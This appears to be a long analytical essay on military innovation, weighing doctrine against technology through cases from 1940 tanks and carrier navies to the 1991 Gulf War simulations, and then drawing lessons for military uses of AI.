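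Firearms also shaped the organizations that used them. Portuguese traders brought matchlocks to Japan in 1543, and Japanese commanders seem to have developed their own forms of rotating fire within a few decades, although historians dispute the details. The weapon's slow loading gave armies on opposite sides of the world the same problem, and they arrived at similar solutions. Doctrine determined which armies solved it first and how well.

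### Tanks in 1940

Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle. At Cambrai in November 1917, its Third Army used them together with aircraft to open an eight-mile gap in the German lines, as The National Interest's *No End of a Lesson* recounts. The Treaty of Versailles then barred Germany from owning tanks, and the German army developed much of its armored doctrine with dummy tanks. Yet Germany used tanks to defeat France in 1940.

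The Germans attacked with about 2,500 tanks, while the French alone had more than 3,000. Roughly three in five German tanks carried nothing heavier than machine guns or a 20 mm cannon, and the heavy French Char B1 could withstand most German anti-tank guns. But French tanks were harder to fight in. UK Land Power's *The light army / heavy army cycle* (2021) notes that most of the tanks France bought were two-man light models. One man drove, and the other had to command, load, aim and fire. Many of these tanks had no radio. That would have mattered less in the role France had planned for them, moving at walking pace beside infantry. So the two armies' equipment differed, partly because of doctrine.

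Germany concentrated its tanks in ten panzer divisions. CSET describes the organizational change as separating tanks from soldiers moving on foot, but the panzer divisions also had their own motorized infantry, artillery, engineers and anti-tank guns. The political scientist Kendrick Kuo emphasizes this in *Dangerous Changes* (2022), where he argues that the picture of a fully mechanized German army with a revolutionary method is a myth. Most of that army moved on foot, by rail or behind horses. Radios and engines let a select group of divisions use the infiltration tactics of 1918 at a much higher speed. If Kuo is right, the most famous RMA sped up existing methods, which is close to what Biddle's theory of the modern system would predict.

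French tanks could do well when the organization around them worked. The cavalry's mechanized divisions, which combined good tanks with motorized infantry, fought two panzer divisions for three days at Hannut in Belgium and slowed them down. But a newer French armored division was waiting for fuel near Flavion when German tanks reached it, and it lost most of its tanks within about a day.

Other factors also helped Germany defeat France. Infantry and engineers made the decisive crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in rubber boats, with heavy air support, and the tanks followed over a bridge. France had meanwhile sent its best mobile reserve toward the Netherlands, far from the breakthrough. A French general with the same tanks and doctrine but a better plan might have held out much longer. We can't tell from one campaign how much of the result was due to the panzer division and how much to the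 French high command's mistake.

### Three carrier navies

Britain was also first with the aircraft carrier. In July 1918, seven fighters flew from HMS *Furious* and destroyed two German airships in their sheds, and by the end of the war the Royal Navy had a ship with a full-length flight deck. But the new Royal Air Force had taken over naval aviation that spring, and the Navy regained full control only in 1939. Ambitious naval officers had little reason to build a career around aircraft that belonged to another service. When the Second World War began, Britain's carriers were good, but the planes they carried were outdated.

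The US Navy began exploring carrier warfare before it had a fleet of carriers. *Innovating For Great Power Competition*, a study by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, describes a war game at the Naval War College in the fall of 1923. The American side had five carriers, more than any navy then owned. It sent 200 aircraft in a single strike and crippled the enemy's carriers and a battleship. Games like this suggested that the number of planes a carrier could launch at once mattered a great deal, since the first large strike might wreck the other side's flight decks.

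Joseph Reeves, who took charge of the fleet's aircraft in 1925, tested new ways of handling planes on the *Langley*, the first American carrier. His crews parked planes on deck instead of taking each one below after it landed, and they practiced until landings took much less time. The ship was soon operating more than forty aircraft, up from about a dozen. The hull hadn't changed, so this is a clear example of force employment.

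Japan had comparable ships and, in 1941, better carrier aircraft. The early war doesn't support very well CSET's view that the American victory came from distinctive operating patterns and structures. Japan was the first to mass its carriers, sending six against Pearl Harbor while the US Navy still tended to use its own singly or in pairs. At Midway in June 1942, the Americans sank four Japanese carriers and lost one. Their attacks were badly coordinated, but they knew where to wait because they had broken Japanese codes.

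Training was probably the organizational difference that hurt Japan most. The Japanese navy kept its skilled pilots in combat until they died, while the Americans sent many of theirs home to teach. At the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, Japan lost roughly 300 aircraft on the first day and the United States about 30. By then the Americans also had more carriers, newer fighters and better radar. Because the United States had the advantage in doctrine, industry and technology at the same time, their effects can't be separated in this case.

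The British navy's record includes innovation as well as failure. In November 1940, 21 British biplanes put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto. New British carriers had armored flight decks and originally carried about 35 planes, compared with about 80 on a large American carrier. This design was poorly suited to a fleet battle in the Pacific but made more sense in the Mediterranean, where land-based bombers were always close. HMS *Illustrious* survived hits there that might have sunk an unarmored ship. Navies with similar technology may use it differently because they expect different wars.

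### Dupuy's six exceptions

Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel turned combat historian, studied a much longer period. In a 1980 book excerpted in the Dupuy Institute's *U.S. Army Releases New Iraq War History*, he concluded that weapons and tactics have seldom suited each other, so battles have tended to be bloody and inconclusive. He found only six tactical systems in which the two clearly matched and brought decisive results with few losses: those of Alexander, the Roman generals Scipio and Flaminius, Genghis Khan, the English kings of the Hundred Years' War, Napoleon, and the Germans around 1940.

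Dupuy thought that fitting a weapon into a suitable organization and set of tactics had mattered more than inventing it. He thought that from the mid-nineteenth century on, this required capable military leaders, coordination of a country's industry and science with its armed forces, and opportunities to learn from actual combat. Peacetime forces lack those opportunities, so they have to guess which organization and tactics will suit a new weapon.

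His list includes nothing between about 1350 and 1800, although Roberts and Parker placed their military revolution in those centuries. The English system depended on the longbow, and Salinas and LeVay point out that it needed open ground, prepared positions and time to set up. The English used it to slaughter French attackers at Crécy in 1346 and Agincourt in 1415, but opponents who moved quickly could deny them those conditions.

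Dupuy's finding is also partly circular. He counted a system only if it won decisively and with few losses, which excludes an army that matched its weapons and tactics well but faced an equally good opponent. Two such armies would fight to the same stalemate, with heavy losses, as two armies that had matched their weapons and tactics badly. His list is therefore better evidence that lopsided success is rare than that good tactics are rare.

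### Heralded revolutions that failed

Anyone judging claims about AI needs to know how often inventions hailed as revolutionary turned out to be so. The standard lists of revolutions in military affairs don't give those odds, because they include only the successes. If people at the time hailed twenty inventions as revolutionary and five turned out to be, a historian who studied only those five could learn a lot about how revolutions happen, but not that the odds were one in four.

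CSBA acknowledges that studies of innovation favor large successes. Kuo cites a 2006 review by Adam Grissom, which found that researchers counted reforms as innovations only if they improved effectiveness. According to one set of reading notes on Krepinevich's *The Origins of Victory* (2023), he defines military innovation as a major increase in effectiveness, so a harmful change cannot count as an innovation.

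Failed military revolutions are easy to find. In the 1880s, a group of French naval thinkers known as the Jeune École, or "young school", argued that cheap torpedo boats had made the battleship obsolete. They expected swarms of these boats to drive the British fleet from the French coast while fast cruisers attacked British trade. Their leader, Admiral Théophile Aube, became navy minister in 1886, halted work on battleships and ordered dozens of torpedo boats. The boats performed badly in rough seas. Other navies gave their battleships searchlights and quick-firing guns, and Britain developed the destroyer to hunt torpedo boats. France went back to battleships after losing years of construction.

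The torpedo turned out to be as important as Aube believed, though. In 1917 German submarines sank merchant ships so quickly that British leaders feared losing the war. The Jeune École was wrong about the boats and the date but partly right about the weapon, so whether it counts as a failure depends on how long a period one considers.

Prewar hopes for strategic bombing had a similar history. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in 1921 that fleets of bombers could destroy cities and break a nation's will before its army had done much fighting. British planners in 1937 expected a German air offensive to kill 600,000 people in 60 days. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, and Britain didn't surrender. Bombers also had trouble hitting their targets. A 1941 British study found that only about a third of crews who reported attacking their target had come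 within five miles of it. Bombing eventually did great damage to Germany's fuel supply, but only after long-range fighters could protect the bombers, and it contributed to a long war of attrition instead of making one unnecessary.

The US Army's Pentomic division was a more complete failure. Nuclear weapons had made massed troops an easy target, and the Army was losing money and divisions to the other services. In October 1956 its chief of staff, Maxwell Taylor, announced a new structure. Each infantry division would have five battle groups that could scatter to survive a nuclear strike, fight on their own and come together to attack. Enthusiasts expected the technology it needed to be developed later. CSBA describes Army interest in jeeps that could hover and fly, and in a one-man platform held up by two propellers.

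Radios of the period couldn't reliably connect a commander to such scattered units, and the Army never got the aircraft it needed to supply them. Even when the radios worked, a commander struggled to direct five battle groups at once. The Army hadn't tested the division in maneuvers before adopting it, so it discovered many of the flaws afterward. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the division was also too light for conventional combat. General Paul Freeman later said that thinking about the reform made him shudder. The Army began to undo it in 1960.

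The Army's Pentomic reorganization had almost everything that theories of innovation recommend: a real threat, support at the top, new ideas and new units. President Eisenhower also backed it, but Bacevich (1986) explains in *The Pentomic Era* that Eisenhower hoped smaller divisions would let him cut the Army's total strength, whereas its generals wanted more people and more divisions. The effort was still useful, because the Army's interest in mobility on a nuclear battlefield led to experiments with armed helicopters, and it later used helicopter-borne units extensively in Vietnam.

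No Pentomic division ever fought a war, so even this failure is a matter of judgment. According to an essay in Military Strategy Magazine, only combat can settle whether an innovation has succeeded. By that standard, many peacetime reforms can't be counted as successes or failures, and we can't calculate a reliable success rate by adding failures to the list. But serious professionals have often made confident predictions of revolution that turned out to be wrong.

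Skeptics of new weapons have also been wrong. Grossman observes in *Book Review* that people have been belittling new military technology since at least the machine gun. A fair tally of past predictions would include weapons that experts dismissed but that later mattered a great deal, and nobody has compiled a list of those.

### When innovation makes an army worse

Kuo argues that some innovations leave a force weaker than if it had changed nothing. He thinks this is most likely when a military service takes on more commitments while its resources shrink. Ordinary improvements then seem hopeless, so officers become receptive to radical proposals. They interpret weak evidence generously and adopt the new method before testing it properly. Because money is short, they pay for it by cutting capabilities that work. If the new method then performs poorly in war, the force can no longer fall back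 on the old one.

His main example is the British army between the world wars. It had to police an empire that covered a quarter of the globe, but within about two years of the armistice it had shrunk from 3.5 million men to 350,000. Tank advocates such as J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart proposed to solve this with formations made up almost entirely of tanks, which would race into the enemy's rear and paralyze its command. These formations would need far fewer men than the infantry and artillery they replaced.

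The British army tested mechanized forces in several exercises between the wars. In 1927, an experimental force failed to take its objective because an ordinary infantry division marched overnight and got there first. In 1928, a similar division with some added tanks and guns held the force to a draw. The tanks lost a larger trial in 1934, after the opposing side blocked their retreat with mines and anti-tank guns. Supporters had an explanation each time. Liddell Hart complained that umpires let the defenders represent anti-tank guns with flags, which were much cheaper than real guns. After 1934, tank officers blamed the commander. The last armored division designed before the Second World War had only one infantry battalion, though four later became standard.

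In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, the British usually had more tanks and artillery than the Germans but kept losing. German units lured British tanks toward hidden lines of anti-tank guns. Infantry could have spotted those guns and artillery could have suppressed them, but the tanks had outrun both or had never trained to work with them. British infantry had learned to rely on tanks for protection and was also weaker than it needed to be.

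The Eighth Army's results improved when it brought back the methods of 1918. Before the Second Battle of El Alamein, it spent almost two months rehearsing infantry assaults behind heavy artillery fire. Its commander, Bernard Montgomery, predicted 10 to 12 days of fighting and had his medical services prepare for 13,000 casualties. The battle lasted 12 days, and the army suffered 13,110 casualties.

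Kuo argues persuasively that the army should have taken warning from the exercises, but the account of the desert is less conclusive. By Alamein the British also had new American Sherman tanks, and Rommel was short of fuel, so the British had other advantages when they returned to older tactics. Kuo points out that they had outnumbered the Germans in earlier defeats too. That makes numbers a poor explanation for the victory, but it doesn't rule out the better tanks.

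The book reviewed in StrategyPage's *Book Review* finds that the same army failed to build a mechanized force in which the different arms worked together. The review adds that cooperation between British ground and air forces didn't recover its 1918 standard until 1942 or 1943. These failures might reflect harmful innovation, or ordinary neglect by a country that didn't want to fight another land war. Advocates of armored warfare were hardly to blame for the decline in air support. The distinction matters because reckless innovation calls for more patience, while neglect calls for more money.

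Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, adds two comparisons, one of American strategic air forces before and during the Korean War and one of the Pentomic division and its successor. Three comparisons can show that harmful innovation happens, but not how common it is. George Mason University's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025) reports that Kuo is finishing a book on the subject.

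In The National Interest's *Marine Generals*, critics of the US Marine Corps already use Kuo's argument against its Force Design 2030 plan. They say the Marines gave up about half of their combined-arms capabilities to pay for weapons that are still years away. That resembles the British case, but Kuo's theory is about forces whose commitments grow as their resources shrink, so it doesn't fit every trade of old weapons for new ones. An essay in War Room, published by the Army War College in July 2026, uses the same example to argue more broadly that an interest in revolutions tends to distract people from whatever isn't new.

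### The defenders' reply

Nuclear weapons are good evidence for the view that a new technology can itself revolutionize war. Dupuy accepted them as the one exception to his rule that no weapon changes war or the balance of power until an army builds a tactical system around it. American strategy in the early 1950s already relied on the threat of nuclear attack, but the Army had no settled idea of how to fight on a nuclear battlefield. In 1954 John Cushman, then a major and later a lieutenant general, wrote that he didn't know what the Army's mission was or how it planned to fulfill it. The Pentomic division, the Army's attempt to catch up, failed without making nuclear weapons any less important.

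Nuclear weapons are a narrow exception. They need bombers or missiles and people to operate them, but their effect on a city doesn't depend on skillful coordination with infantry, and a city can't disperse or take cover. Most military uses of AI are different because they help people find targets, make decisions or coordinate, so the benefit depends on what the rest of the force does next. A few possible uses are closer to nuclear weapons. If AI enabled one country to track all of another's missile submarines, governments would have to rethink deterrence long before their militaries had revised their doctrine.

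The second part of the reply is that a force without the new technology may be unable to compete at all. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns, modern rifles and artillery killed about 10,000 attackers and lost fewer than 50 men. Better drill wouldn't have saved the Sudanese army. In April 1945, American carrier planes sank the *Yamato*, one of the two largest battleships ever built, with the loss of about ten aircraft. Krepinevich warns in *The Origins of Victory* that countries that fall behind in a military revolution can suffer catastrophic disadvantage. *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, Overy's 2024 review of that book, describes catching up with a rival's new technology or methods as a constant of military history.

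The comparisons that skeptics like best can understate the importance of technology. The German and French armies had similar tanks, so doctrine explains most of the difference between them. If we compared either army with one that had no tanks, hardware would look much more important. Both findings can be true, because a military may need the new technology to stay in the contest and still need better doctrine to win it.

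### Using the cases to think about AI

We can't use past revolutions to estimate the probability that AI will cause another. There are too few of them, historians chose them because they succeeded, and most involve the same few armies and navies. Failed attempts show that a persuasive theory and enthusiasm among senior leaders aren't enough to cause a revolution, but the next enthusiasts could still be right.

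The cases are useful for deciding what evidence to look for. If several armed forces buy similar AI models, differences in their performance will be better evidence about doctrine and training than about the models. The interwar exercises suggest that it also matters who designs the tests. The director of the 1928 British maneuvers set out to expose the armored force's limitations and succeeded, but the army's leaders kept their plans. A military that runs demanding trials of AI and changes course because of them deserves more confidence than one that only stages demonstrations. Another useful piece of evidence is what a force gives up to pay for AI, since the British army had to relearn during wartime the skills it had neglected.

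Timing is harder to learn from history. An idea can fail on technical grounds and become workable later, which took decades for the Pentomic division. CSBA notes that commanders today can communicate with scattered units in a way that was impossible in the 1950s. AI models improve so quickly that an army could reject a system after a trial even though its main defect would disappear within a year. An army could also reorganize around abilities that developers expect soon but don't deliver.

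The historical cases may be a poor guide to AI because the earlier weapons could not help people work out how to use them. People had to develop the countermarch for the musket and find ways to park more planes on the deck of the carrier *Langley*. Such work took years of argument and experiment, and much of the evidence that doctrine mattered more than technology comes from differences in how people did it. If AI can supply some of that skill, the cases are little help in judging how much faster doctrine might develop or whether armies would trust the results.

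## Statistics and simulations of past battles

Conclusions drawn from case histories are open to dispute because they depend on which cases are chosen. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by comparing many wars or battles, and by simulating one battle under different conditions. The comparisons have given weak and partly contradictory results. The simulation, of an American victory over Iraqi troops in 1991, gave much clearer results, but it covers a single engagement in a desert.

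### Predicting who wins wars

Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004), as summarized in the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), divides existing explanations of victory into three kinds. Some are based on resources, such as troops, population or military spending. Others are based on technology, either whether the weapons of a period favor attackers in general or which of two opponents has the better ones. The rest are based on force employment, meaning how a military uses its troops and weapons. Military historians and staff officers study force employment closely, but people who build mathematical models of combat tend to treat it as a constant or leave it out because they don't think they can measure it.

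Many of these models go back to equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose two forces have A and B vehicles, and each vehicle destroys enemy vehicles at a rate of a or b. In the best-known version, losses over time follow two rules:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

In Lanchester's square law, two forces are evenly matched when aA² = bB², where A and B are the sizes of the forces and a and b are the effectiveness of their weapons. A force half the size of its enemy therefore needs weapons four times as effective to match it. The equation can account for differences in tactics only through a and b, which modelers often base on weapon performance. The Dupuy Institute notes that nobody has found empirical support for Lanchester's theory, or for the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength.

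Biddle tested how well standard measures of resources, such as population, economic output and military spending, predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars. They did only slightly better than a coin toss. He also compared the average year in which each side's weapons had entered service, and found that the side with newer weapons won about half the time. He acknowledged that predictions based on force employment also had a poor record.

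A government that expects to lose badly will often give in without fighting, so in an unusually large share of the wars that do happen, the weaker side had some reason for hope. Comparing only those wars makes strength look less important than it is, so a result near 50 percent doesn't mean that resources are useless in a fight.

Small samples are another problem. Ludvík, in *The Poverty of Statistics*, looked at nine conflicts between great powers over 160 years. The side that had spent more on its military before the war won six of them, and the side with the larger peacetime army won four. Ludvík takes this as a sign that the link between such figures and victory is blurry. But nine wars can't show much either way, since guessing by coin flip would pick at least six of the nine winners about a quarter of the time.

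Other researchers disagree with Biddle about resources. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and military capability as predictors of victory in wars between states. All three contributed, but relative military capability was the strongest and most consistent predictor. The study also found that the supposed tendency of democracies to win depended on whether Israel was counted as a Western country. That reclassifying one country can change a finding is a reason for caution about fine distinctions between rival theories, including the study's ranking of capability first.

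### Comparing battles

Wars are a crude test of how well armies fight, because a good army can lose through bad strategy or a lack of allies. Battles test Biddle's theory more directly, and there are many more of them. In *On the Production of Victory*, Rotte and Schmidt (2002) analyzed battles from 1600 to 1973 as an economist might analyze factories, with success as the output and troop numbers, leadership, morale and surprise as inputs. They estimated how much each input contributed without trying to model the steps in between.

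Rotte and Schmidt found that superior numbers remained crucial across nearly four centuries of battles. Leadership, morale and surprise also continued to matter despite advances in weapons. This is evidence against the view that technology has made soldiers less important, but it doesn't fully support Biddle either, who argues that numbers count for little unless an army can keep its people alive. The two positions are compatible if most opposing armies were about equally good at surviving, because the larger one would then tend to win.

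Historians have to rate most of the human factors by judgment. A six-volume compilation prepared for the US Army in 1983 and listed in the Dupuy Institute's catalog covers 600 land battles over the same period and includes such ratings. Anyone who rates a general's leadership already knows whether the general won. If victory makes leaders look better, some of the link between leadership and victory comes from the ratings themselves. Troop counts also have errors, but they are less open to this bias.

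Long-run trends depend less on such ratings. *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, a statistical thesis by Yigit, a Turkish army officer, found that daily casualty rates fell steadily over four centuries while armies spread out more. Weapons became far deadlier over the same period, so casualty rates presumably fell because armies learned to offer fewer targets. This supports Biddle's claim that armies can adapt to lethal weapons, although the trend alone can't show which adaptations mattered most.

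*What Determines Military Victory?* (Grauer and Horowitz, 2012) tests Biddle's modern system. The test requires knowing which armies used the system, but databases of wars list soldiers and spending, not whether infantry moved under covering fire. Researchers have to judge that from accounts of the fighting. As with ratings of leadership, the outcome can bias their judgment, because good tactics are easier to see in an attack that succeeded.

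Statistical tests can also miss the pattern Biddle predicts, in which skill matters most when weapons are very lethal and the two sides differ in skill. A model that gives skill the same effect in every war would average the wars in which it was decisive with those in which it hardly mattered. To test whether the effects of skill and technology depend on each other, one would ideally change each separately in the same battle.

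### Why the Coalition lost so few soldiers in 1991

In early 1991 an American-led Coalition of 795,000 troops drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and lost 240 people, about one in 3,300. Biddle (1996) calculates in *Victory Misunderstood* that this loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland and France in 1939 and 1940. The most accurate forecast of Coalition losses published before the war was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by more than a factor of ten. Many American planners concluded that a revolution in military affairs had begun.

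Biddle tested the usual explanations for the outcome of the 1991 Gulf War by looking for parts of the war where they shouldn't have applied. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armored vehicles survived the bombing, which is evidence against the explanation that air power had won the war before the ground attack. Many conscripts at the border surrendered, but the elite Republican Guard, which had lost less than a quarter of its tanks, fought. By Biddle's lowest estimate, 600 tanks and 600 other armored vehicles resisted.

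In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli ones. At that rate, 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed about 160 vehicles, but they destroyed around 40.

The quality of the American M1A1 tank alone does not seem to explain the low American losses in the 1991 Gulf War. The M1A1 had thermal sights, which detect heat and so work at night and through dust, and a gun that could destroy a tank at 3,000 meters. But most of the US Marines' tanks were M60A1s, a 1960s model without thermal sights, and the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army. In hundreds of earlier mock battles at the Army's National Training Center in California, American units with M1A1s almost always lost to American soldiers playing an enemy with Soviet-designed T-72s.

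Numerical superiority doesn't explain the Coalition's low losses well either. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of about equal size in prepared positions and destroyed it without losing a soldier. The Coalition's troops were also much more skilled than Iraq's, but the Israelis had a large advantage in skill in 1967, as did the British against Italian troops in 1941 and Argentine conscripts in 1982, and they all lost soldiers at ten or more times the Coalition's rate.

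Biddle argues that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. Poor preparation had always gotten soldiers killed, but an army could survive it against infantry with short-range weapons. The weapons of 1991 could find and destroy exposed vehicles from kilometers away, so the same mistakes became catastrophic. The attackers also needed enough skill to exploit those mistakes.

### The battle of 73 Easting

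On the afternoon of February 26, 1991, part of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was advancing through a sandstorm across nearly flat desert when it ran into a brigade of the Iraqi Republican Guard's Tawakalna division near a map line called 73 Easting. The Americans were supposed to find the Iraqi defenses and hold them in place for heavier forces coming up behind. Instead, Captain H. R. McMaster's troop of nine M1 tanks and twelve Bradley fighting vehicles attacked at once, hitting 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armored vehicles in about 40 minutes.

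Two neighboring troops did much the same. The Americans beat off counterattacks, and by the end of the night the Iraqis had lost 113 armored vehicles and about 600 people. Iraqi fire had destroyed one Bradley and killed one of its crew. The Americans lost another vehicle to friendly fire.

The American crews shot very well, hitting with 182 of 215 shots, but the Iraqis also made their job easier. The Guard piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground and hiding the soil, as a Western army would have done. The sand couldn't stop a tank round, and the piles were the only visible feature for miles. The forward Iraqi observation posts were destroyed without alerting the commander, who didn't treat their silence as a warning. The Guard also barely used its artillery and laid no systematic minefields.

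Weeks of bombing made the lack of warning worse, and so helped ground forces destroy tanks that aircraft hadn't hit. Iraqi crews had learned that aircraft attacked vehicles, so they spent much of their time in shelters. When the first tanks exploded, many apparently thought it was another air raid and stayed under cover. In one American troop's sector, the Americans observed no return fire until 18 minutes after contact with the main Iraqi line.

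### Refighting the battle on a computer

Soon after the war, the US Army, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Institute for Defense Analyses reconstructed the battle minute by minute. They surveyed the ground, interviewed participants and showed them a three-dimensional replay to find errors and gaps. Biddle then used runs of the Army's Janus combat simulation in which the researchers changed a few conditions of the battle and left the rest as they were.

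In the simulation, analysts could remove two American technologies, thermal sights and the control of the air that kept Iraqi crews out of their vehicles. They could also correct two Iraqi mistakes, poor positions and lack of warning. In one run, they lowered American skill by spreading the attackers out in small groups over about 30 kilometers, as a poorly trained unit might have done after a long march. The real American force had 68 armored vehicles.

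| Run | American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| A | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Neither | Almost 50 |
| B | Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| C | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions | About 2 |
| D | Air supremacy only | Poor positions | 39 |
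| E | Air supremacy only | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| F | Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| G | Thermal sights and air supremacy, but a strung-out attack | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

When the researchers corrected both mistakes in run A, Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. The Americans' loss-exchange ratio, meaning losses inflicted divided by losses suffered, fell from 43 to about 0.6. The American tanks, sights and ammunition were identical in the two runs, so a Lanchester model that took its numbers from the weapons would not have shown any of this change.

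Thermal sights help only if the target is exposed. In run A, the Iraqi tanks waited below ground level, with only the commander looking out, and moved up to fire when they spotted an attacker. The Americans could have seen exposed tanks through the storm at long range, but there were none. So the fighting took place at close range, where the Iraqis could see too.

These figures also show what Biddle means by an interaction. Digging better positions alone raised American losses from 2 vehicles to 5, and giving a warning alone barely changed them. If these effects simply added up, correcting both Iraqi mistakes would have produced about 5 losses, but it produced almost 50. With their full technology, the Americans could exploit either mistake to win with few losses, so Iraq gained little until it corrected both.

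A warning helped the defender more against a less advanced attacker. When the Americans had thermal sights, it made almost no difference. A comparison of runs E and D shows that without the sights, a warning raised American losses from 16 to 39. Better weapons therefore left defenders less room for error, which is why Biddle describes technology as a wedge between skilled and unskilled armies.

In these runs, technology sometimes mattered more against a more competent enemy. Thermal sights saved the Americans 14 vehicles when the Iraqis had no warning and poor positions, but 37 when the Iraqis had a warning and only their positions were poor. In the first case, surprise prevented some of the losses that the sights would otherwise have prevented. The sights lost most of their value only when the defense became almost perfect.

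"Almost perfect" is a demanding standard, because Janus gives every crew American-level skill unless someone programs in a mistake. The simulated Iraqis in the base case therefore shot and coordinated their fire much better than the real ones, and those in run A were close to an American unit with Iraqi equipment. To do as well, real Guard units would have needed sweeping reforms, not just better digging and communications.

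The results are also sensitive to details. The Army ran its own version in which the Iraqi tanks were dug in with their turrets showing, instead of waiting completely below ground. Its results looked more like those of runs B and C, in which the Americans still won easily. The simulated Americans also followed the same routes as in the real battle, even when they met a much stronger defense. McMaster said the changes wouldn't have altered his plan of maneuver, but an attacker who was losing dozens of vehicles might have stopped and called for artillery. The base case matched history fairly well, with two American losses compared with one real loss to Iraqi fire, but there is no real battle to check run A against.

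### The dispute over Biddle's explanation

Biddle answered all three published replies to his article, most fully in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997). The political scientist Daryl Press had argued that either skill or technology alone would have been enough for a lopsided victory. As evidence for skill, he cited the Burqan oil field in Kuwait, where lightly equipped Marines defeated an Iraqi counterattack without loss. For technology, he cited Wadi al Batin, where M1A1 tanks beat Iraqi tanks at close range, and argued that the M1A1's armor made it nearly invulnerable.

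Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, and defenders have often repelled clumsy attacks at little cost. The surprise of 1991 was that the Coalition lost so few soldiers while attacking prepared positions. He also denied that Wadi al Batin showed what would happen against skilled defenders. At least 76 Iraqi tanks took part and scored between 4 and 11 hits at very short range against exposed targets. They still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting the side or rear, where the armor is thinner.

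Biddle's argument about Wadi al Batin is stronger, because a battle against poor gunners can't show that good ones would have failed. The Marines' experience is harder for him to explain. They fought in conditions similar to run E of the simulation, with control of the air, few thermal sights and an enemy who made many mistakes. In that run, the attackers lost 16 of 68 vehicles, nearly a quarter. The Marines also attacked prepared positions, but the whole Coalition lost only about 15 tanks.

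The most likely reason is that real Iraqi gunners were much worse than the simulated ones. The Marines also estimated that most of the armored vehicles destroyed on their front were empty. If so, the simulation probably overstates how much the Coalition needed thermal sights against the army it fought. Biddle replies that high-technology aircraft had created the openings the Marines used. But if "technology" is defined that broadly, it is hard to find any Coalition unit that fought without it.

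Biddle and Press were also answering different questions. Biddle wanted to explain a loss rate at least ten times lower than in any earlier comparable campaign, while Press wanted to explain a rout, which he put in the same category as Israel's victory in 1967. Biddle is right that something new must explain an unprecedented result. However, a government deciding whether to fight may care more about whether it will win than about whether it loses one soldier in 300 or one in 3,000, and Press's view that Iraq would have lost anyway seems hard to dispute.

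Thomas Keaney defended the importance of air power. The simulation partly supports him, because air supremacy cut American losses from 40 vehicles to 16 when the Americans lacked thermal sights. But it did so by keeping Iraqi crews out of their tanks, and the Iraqis could have countered that with a timely warning. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts proposed that the Coalition won because of better "situation awareness", meaning knowledge of where both sides' forces were and what they were doing. Their explanation overlaps with Biddle's. Thermal sights and advance warning both determine who sees the other first, and in the simulation the defenders' skill at hiding could remove much of that advantage.

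### Skill, technology and AI

We could learn more about AI from these studies if they measured technology better. The average year in which weapons entered service is a reasonable measure if new weapons replace old ones at about the same pace everywhere. But it misses upgrades such as a new sight on an old tank, which would have been a large omission in 1991. It would miss almost all of the effect of AI software, because two armies could fly the same drones and use very different software to find targets. A researcher would need to know which software each unit had, whether it worked on the day of the battle and whether anyone trusted it.

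Even with perfect measures, the effects of skill and weapons would be hard to separate, because skilled armies tend to have better weapons. Rich countries can pay for both, and armies that train hard also tend to choose and maintain equipment well. Suppose that in 36 of 40 wars the more skilled side also had the newer weapons. Only the other four would help to separate the two causes, and some peculiarity of one war could decide the result. The training center in California is useful because it gives the inferior tanks to a very good unit. Less skilled armies with better weapons are rarer in the records, though in June 2014 Iraqi troops with plenty of American equipment fled Mosul before a much smaller Islamic State force. Corruption and morale had a lot to do with that collapse, so it doesn't isolate the effect of skill either.

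Biddle accepted that his conclusions came from the technology of 1991 and that future weapons might change how battles work. AI raises a different problem, because it might blur the distinction between technology and skill. The researchers could vary the two separately in the simulation because thermal sights don't do the tasks they counted as skill, such as digging trenches or checking on outposts. Software might help with the second task, for example by raising an alarm when an outpost fails to report. No battle in these data sets contains a technology that could supply much of an army's skill, so the data can't show how large an effect such a technology would have.

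In the simulation, software that corrected only the Iraqis' lack of warning would have moved them from the base case to run C, where they still destroyed only about two American vehicles. Against an attacker without thermal sights, the same correction would have more than doubled the attacker's losses. If this pattern holds more widely, a poorly trained army that uses AI to fix one of its many weaknesses may do noticeably better against its neighbors but no better against the United States.

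## How forecasts of military transformation have fared since 1991

The decade after the 1991 Gulf War is a good test of the discontinuity case. American officers and officials made much the same claims for sensors, computer networks and precision weapons that others now make for AI, and they often gave dates. The National Interest's *Nothing New* argues that recent predictions about swarms of intelligent machines repackage the earlier ones. The United States soon used the 1990s technology in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, so we can compare the earlier predictions with what happened.

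### What the forecasters expected

Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the mid-1990s, was among the most ambitious forecasters. In his introduction to Libicki and Johnson's *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (1995), he described three kinds of equipment that the Pentagon was buying separately: wide-area sensors, computers and communications that turn the data into orders, and accurate weapons. He argued that connecting them into a "system of systems" would let American forces understand everything of military significance far better than any opponent. They could assign each task to the most suitable unit, assess the damage quickly and act again before the enemy responded. Owens thought the United States could complete this change early in the 21st century, years or perhaps decades before any other country.

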